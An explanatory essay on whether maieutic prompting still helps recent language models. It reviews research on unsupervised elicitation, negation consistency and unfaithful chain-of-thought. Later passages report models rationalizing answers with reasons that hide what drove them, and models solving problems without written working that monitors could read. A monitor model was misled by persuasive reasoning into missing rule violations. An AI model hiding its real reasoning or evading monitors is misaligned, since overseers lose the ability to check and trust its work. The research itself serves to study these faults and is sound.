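ICM uses no correct answers, so the information in its labels must come from somewhere else. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, trace it to what the model learned in its original training. They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of its joint probability, found by adding the answers one at a time:

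log P(a₁) + log P(a₂ | a₁) + log P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

ICM uses a similar sum, in which each label depends on all the others. Qiu and colleagues studied the case where a few correct labels are available and the method also favours coherent answers. They proved a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. This bound is best when the model's probabilities match the process that produced the correct answers as closely as possible. For the case with no labels, they offer a conjecture. Their result resembles Lewis's view of witnesses in that agreement is useful only if the sources already have some credibility.

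Wen and colleagues designed a task that ICM should be unable to solve. They paired poems so that only one poem in each pair mentioned the sun, and counted that one as better. They told the model only to choose the better poem. Nothing in its training connects good poetry with the sun, and ICM did no better than guessing. They conclude that ICM can bring out only concepts already salient, meaning prominent in how the model represents the task.

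A harder problem arises when something in the data is more salient than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods on such data. They replaced ICM with a method that takes less compute, in which a model labels examples, then labels them again with the first labels as context. Earlier work had found that this method's labels are about as accurate as ICM's, so the results are indirect evidence about ICM.

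In one test, each mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. In another test, the methods had to judge whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all of them, including the substitute for ICM, gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy. A set of labels that sorts statements by party is highly predictable and can also pass simple logical checks.

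The methods also failed to distinguish questions that have no correct answer from those that do. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with statements of political values, and every method that was not given correct labels for this mixture was about as confident on the values as on the mathematics. Maieutic prompting could make a similar error, because its solver must return True or False even when a claim is a matter of opinion.

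People would mainly use such methods on questions for which they have no reliable answers, such as whether an AI system is breaking the law in ways a human wouldn't notice. Canavan and colleagues point out that nobody could then check the labels, so a method could keep giving wrong ones without anyone finding out.

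## Does the method still suit newer models?

Jung and colleagues designed maieutic prompting around the faults of an early GPT-3, which gave the same verdict on a statement and its opposite in 33% of the cases they inspected. The method has less to correct in a newer model that rarely does this. The solver also needs a usable measure of the model's confidence, which is harder to get from a model that reasons at length before it answers.

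### Verdicts on a statement and its negation

Models newer than GPT-3 have also contradicted themselves in this way. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, a 2025 survey, gives the example of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which answered "true" both to "Is an albatross an organism?" and to the negated question. In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) tested smaller Llama 2 models and Google's Gemma 2B, mostly making the opposite of a fact by swapping in a different entity. This works when the original is known to be true. It would not work for an explanation of unknown truth, because swapping the entity in a false statement can produce another false one, as with "Paris is in Spain" and "Paris is in Italy". The rates they report therefore don't apply to the integrity test.

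*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) is a closer match. Gu and Chen wrote 350 questions, reworded each in four ways, and ran their tests in April 2026. One question asks whether the ground is wet, given that it is raining and that rain always makes the ground wet. One rewording reverses the answer ("Is the ground not wet?"), and another uses a double negative ("Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?").

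| Model | Original question right | Consistent on negation | Consistent on double negative | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 94.6% | 84.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 94.0% | 92.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 93.1% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 92.3% | 95.4% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 86.9% |
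| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 98.6% | 96.0% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 99.1% | 98.0% | 96.9% |

In an appendix, Gu and Chen define the two middle columns as the share of cases in which both answers were correct. That can't be right, since o4-mini scored 99.1% on negation but answered only 98.6% of the original questions correctly. The columns must count pairs of answers that are consistent with each other, whether or not they are correct, which is also what the integrity test checks.

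These models would therefore have passed the test on 92% to 99% of their questions, compared with about 67% for GPT-3, but their questions were much easier. Gu and Chen built them from templates, and some were as simple as whether cats are mammals. GPT-3's questions came from a collection written to mislead a language model.

A high pass rate would make the trees smaller, because an explanation that passes gets no explanations of its own. If the six first-level explanations passed independently at GPT-3's rate, all six would pass for about 9% of claims. At GPT-5.4's rate of 98.6%, all six would pass for 92% of claims. Most trees would then stop after one level, with 6 explanations and 12 verdicts instead of up to 18 explanations and 36 verdicts. They would need less computation but would lack the second level, which added 11.2 points on Com2Sense in 2022. The loss might be smaller now, since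 the second level helped partly by saving unstable explanations from pruning.

The double negatives matter because the prefix "It is wrong to say that" produces one whenever an explanation already contains a "not". GPT-5.4 got all five versions right in only half of the 50 sets built around nested negation. With high reasoning effort, it did so in 94% of them.

More reasoning did not help on every type of question. On the 250 questions about "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times, and all 119 answers were wrong. Maieutic prompting allows only True or False, so it would force a choice between them in such cases, but nobody knows whether that choice would be right.

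Models do much worse when they have to produce an answer than when they judge one. *How Language Models Process Negation*, a May 2026 paper, compared the scores that six open models gave to suitable and unsuitable answers. Llama 3.1 preferred the suitable ones on 95.5% of positive prompts but on only 54.6% of negated ones, which is close to chance. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, from October 2026, reported on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. When a model had answered a question correctly and then received a negated version, it changed its answer in only 28.9% to 62.6% of cases, depending on the model.

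In the six open models of the October study, the more confident a model was in its original answer, the less often that answer changed. If the same were true of verdicts, the integrity test would fail most often on the facts a model is most confident about, and pruning would remove good evidence. Gu and Chen's results suggest that verdicts are far more stable than open answers, but Gu and Chen did not measure confidence.

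### Reasons for incompatible answers

A model's written reasons may also leave out what produced its answer, in which case researchers call the reasoning unfaithful. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added hints to prompts that pointed to a particular answer. The hints shifted the models' answers but did not appear in their written reasoning, as *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) recounts.

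Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same fault without planting hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?" and its counterpart with the two places swapped, so that one answer must be Yes and the other No. The questions covered books, films, people's ages and places, mostly obscure ones. Each model answered every question ten times, reasoning step by step before each answer.

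They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Over all questions of that type, its answers leaned towards Yes or No by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was one where the right answer went against this lean.

For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered No in 198 of 200 attempts when asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned correctly that a place in the Northern Hemisphere can't be south of one in the Southern Hemisphere. But it also answered No in 126 of 200 attempts when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. In one of these, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

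| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
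| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

These rates leave out milder contradictions because the conditions are strict. The models tested were released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models did not always have lower rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning had about four times the rate of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet more room to reason raised its rate slightly, from 2 pairs to 12. The share of questions on which at least one of its ten responses gave no clear answer fell from 27.1% to 6.5%, but with the extra room the model sometimes invented facts to reach a Yes or No. Maieutic prompting could encourage the same behaviour because it has no way to leave a question open.

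Arcuschin and colleagues interpret the pattern as rationalization, in which a leaning towards Yes or No comes first and the reasons follow. The pattern could also arise because the order of the names affects which facts a model recalls, but they have some evidence that this is not the full explanation. In a typical model, the argument changed while the facts stayed the same in about 18% of the unfaithful pairs. They could also partly predict the leaning from the model's activations before it had written any reasoning.

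### Explanations written to order

Unfaithful reasoning is less of a problem for maieutic prompting than for chain of thought, because the method doesn't assume that an explanation reveals why the model gives a verdict. It assigns the model a verdict to defend, then checks the explanation. Jung and colleagues call their explanations "intrinsic", meaning that they take part in the inference. This is true of the solver, since removing an explanation can change its answer. But the belief weights come from GPT-3's direct verdicts, and the tree doesn't show how GPT-3 reached those verdicts.

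The integrity test would catch many of the contradictions that Arcuschin and colleagues found, because it exposes a strong leaning towards Yes or No.

In about half of the unfaithful pairs, the model changed its facts without changing its argument. For example, it might give a film different release dates in the two answers. Asking for reasons on both sides would probably produce more of these changes, but maieutic prompting could make use of them, because a verifier can detect that two dates conflict. A change of argument is harder to detect. "The river is in the Northern Hemisphere" and "the two places are on different continents" are both true, and comparing them doesn't show that the second is a bad reason for answering No.

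There is also some evidence that questioning a model about its own statements is still worthwhile. In a second experiment, Arcuschin and colleagues looked for illogical steps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. In one solution, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example for n = 2, which failed, and concluded that no solution existed for any n of 2 or more. When the researchers showed it this step in a new conversation, it correctly classified the deduction as invalid. DeepSeek R1 also tended to identify its own illogical steps. GPT-3 similarly rejected its own statement about butterflies, although that statement was true.

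Researchers disagree about how much an omission from a model's written reasoning proves. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, describes a 2025 test by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint in only 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model doesn't mention it. For some models, other measures rated more than half of the supposedly unfaithful explanations as faithful. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that even on ordinary prompts without hints, the reasoning sometimes left out important parts of the decision.

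Newer models also depend less on writing their reasoning down. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that allow AI systems to be monitored are weakening. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. A one-sentence explanation from such a model may have little to do with how it reached its verdict.

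Persuasive reasons can also mislead a model that reads them. In a simulation that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of rule violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI did not publish the number of records or explain the result. The verifier in maieutic prompting is partly protected because it sees two short statements at a time, not the whole argument.

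### Where the weights would come from

Calculating a belief weight requires the probability of "True" as the next word, for both a statement and its negation. Anyone who runs an open model can read these probabilities directly, but a company that runs a model on its own servers decides whether to provide them. The version without a verifier also requires the probability of an existing explanation after the opposite verdict, which it uses to calculate relation weights. The company would therefore have to provide probabilities for text supplied by the user as well as text the model writes.

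If a model reasons first, the probability it gives to the final word no longer measures its confidence in the statement. By then the reasoning has usually settled the answer, so the probability will be close to 0 or 1. The relevant figure is an average over all the reasoning R that the model might have written:

p(T | E) = Σ p(R | E) × p(T | E, R)

In practice, the only way to estimate this is to ask many times and count how often the answer is True. Such counts can cause problems in the weight formula. Suppose the model answers True to a statement in 0 of 10 attempts and to its negation in 6 of 10. The weight is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1, the same as if it had accepted the negation all ten times. A belief with a weight of 1 also ties with a relation, which always has a weight of 1, so the solver may have to choose between them arbitrarily. Adding one imaginary True and one imaginary False to each count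 would help, lowering the weight to 0.75 when the model accepts the negation six times and 0.83 when it accepts it ten times.

The Gemini example shows another difficulty. The model answered Yes at most 1% of the time when asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, and at most 37% of the time for the reverse. Taking these as the two probabilities and ignoring the sign, the weight is

(0.37 − 0.01) / (0.37 + 0.01) = 0.95

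Yet the pair fails the integrity test because No was the more common answer to both questions. The method would discard the model's answer, although the difference between the two figures indicates which answer is right. Comparing the figures with each other rather than with 50% would correct for the model's bias towards No, but it would also let in more statements about which the model has very little information.

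Asking the model for a numerical confidence takes less computation and works with any service. The formula still applies, so 90% for a statement and 20% for its negation give a weight of 0.64. But if a model states 90% for almost everything it accepts and 10% for everything it rejects, almost all the weights will be 0.80, and the solver will in effect be counting statements. Arcuschin and colleagues also cite work from 2026 in which models' decisions did not match their stated confidence.

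### How much is left to correct

GPT-3 scored 54.1% on CSQA 2.0 with standard prompting, 40 points below the 94.1% that people reached by majority vote. If a newer model scored 90% when asked directly, it would be about 4 points below the human score, a gap less than half the size of maieutic prompting's 8.7-point lead in 2022.

Recent consistency tests also leave the strongest models little room to improve. In Gu and Chen's test, GPT-5.4 got only 4 of the 350 original questions wrong. In the test by Arcuschin and colleagues, resolving every unfaithful pair correctly would fix about one question per pair, which would raise accuracy by 6.7 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini but by less than 0.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

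Maieutic prompting may also be poorly suited to the errors that remain. It is best at correcting errors that vary from sample to sample, and Tan and colleagues found that larger models make far fewer of those.

None of this settles whether the full method would help a 2026 model. Gu and Chen, like Arcuschin and colleagues, tested individual assumptions without a maieutic tree or a solver, and used different questions from those in the three 2022 benchmarks.

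### A fair comparison

A direct test would run one recent model on the same claims in four ways: with an immediate verdict, with reasoning before the verdict, with a majority vote over several reasoned answers, and with the full maieutic tree. The last three should have the same computing budget.

The size of that budget depends on how the model gives its verdicts in the tree. If an explanation takes 25 tokens and each verdict is a single word, the model writes only about 500 tokens for a full tree, half the smallest reasoning allowance that Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each of the 36 verdicts, the tree takes more than 36,000 tokens. The competing method should then vote over about 36 reasoned answers. Estimating each verdict from ten attempts would raise that number to about 360. The budget should also include the text the model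 reads, since every request in the tree repeats the six solved examples.

*Logically Consistent Language Models via Neurosymbolic Integration* (2025) objects that maieutic prompting, ConCoRD and REFLEX need an external solver each time they answer. In maieutic prompting, the solver takes almost no time compared with running the model, because each tree has at most 19 statements.

If the tree uses a verifier, the competing methods should have access to it too, which they did not in 2022.

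The test would also need enough questions to detect a small gain. If two methods disagree on 10% of claims and one is truly 2 percentage points more accurate, it would take about 2,000 claims to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The CSQA 2.0 development set, with 2,544 questions, is large enough, but those of CREAK (1,371 claims) and Com2Sense (402 pairs of statements) are too small. All three benchmarks have been public for years, so newly written claims would be safer because a recent model may have seen the benchmark answers in training.

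Those claims should come in opposite pairs, with separate counts of pairs with both answers right, one right and both wrong. A tree could then get credit for correcting a contradiction only when it replaced it with two right answers, and the counts would also show any rise in pairs with both answers wrong.
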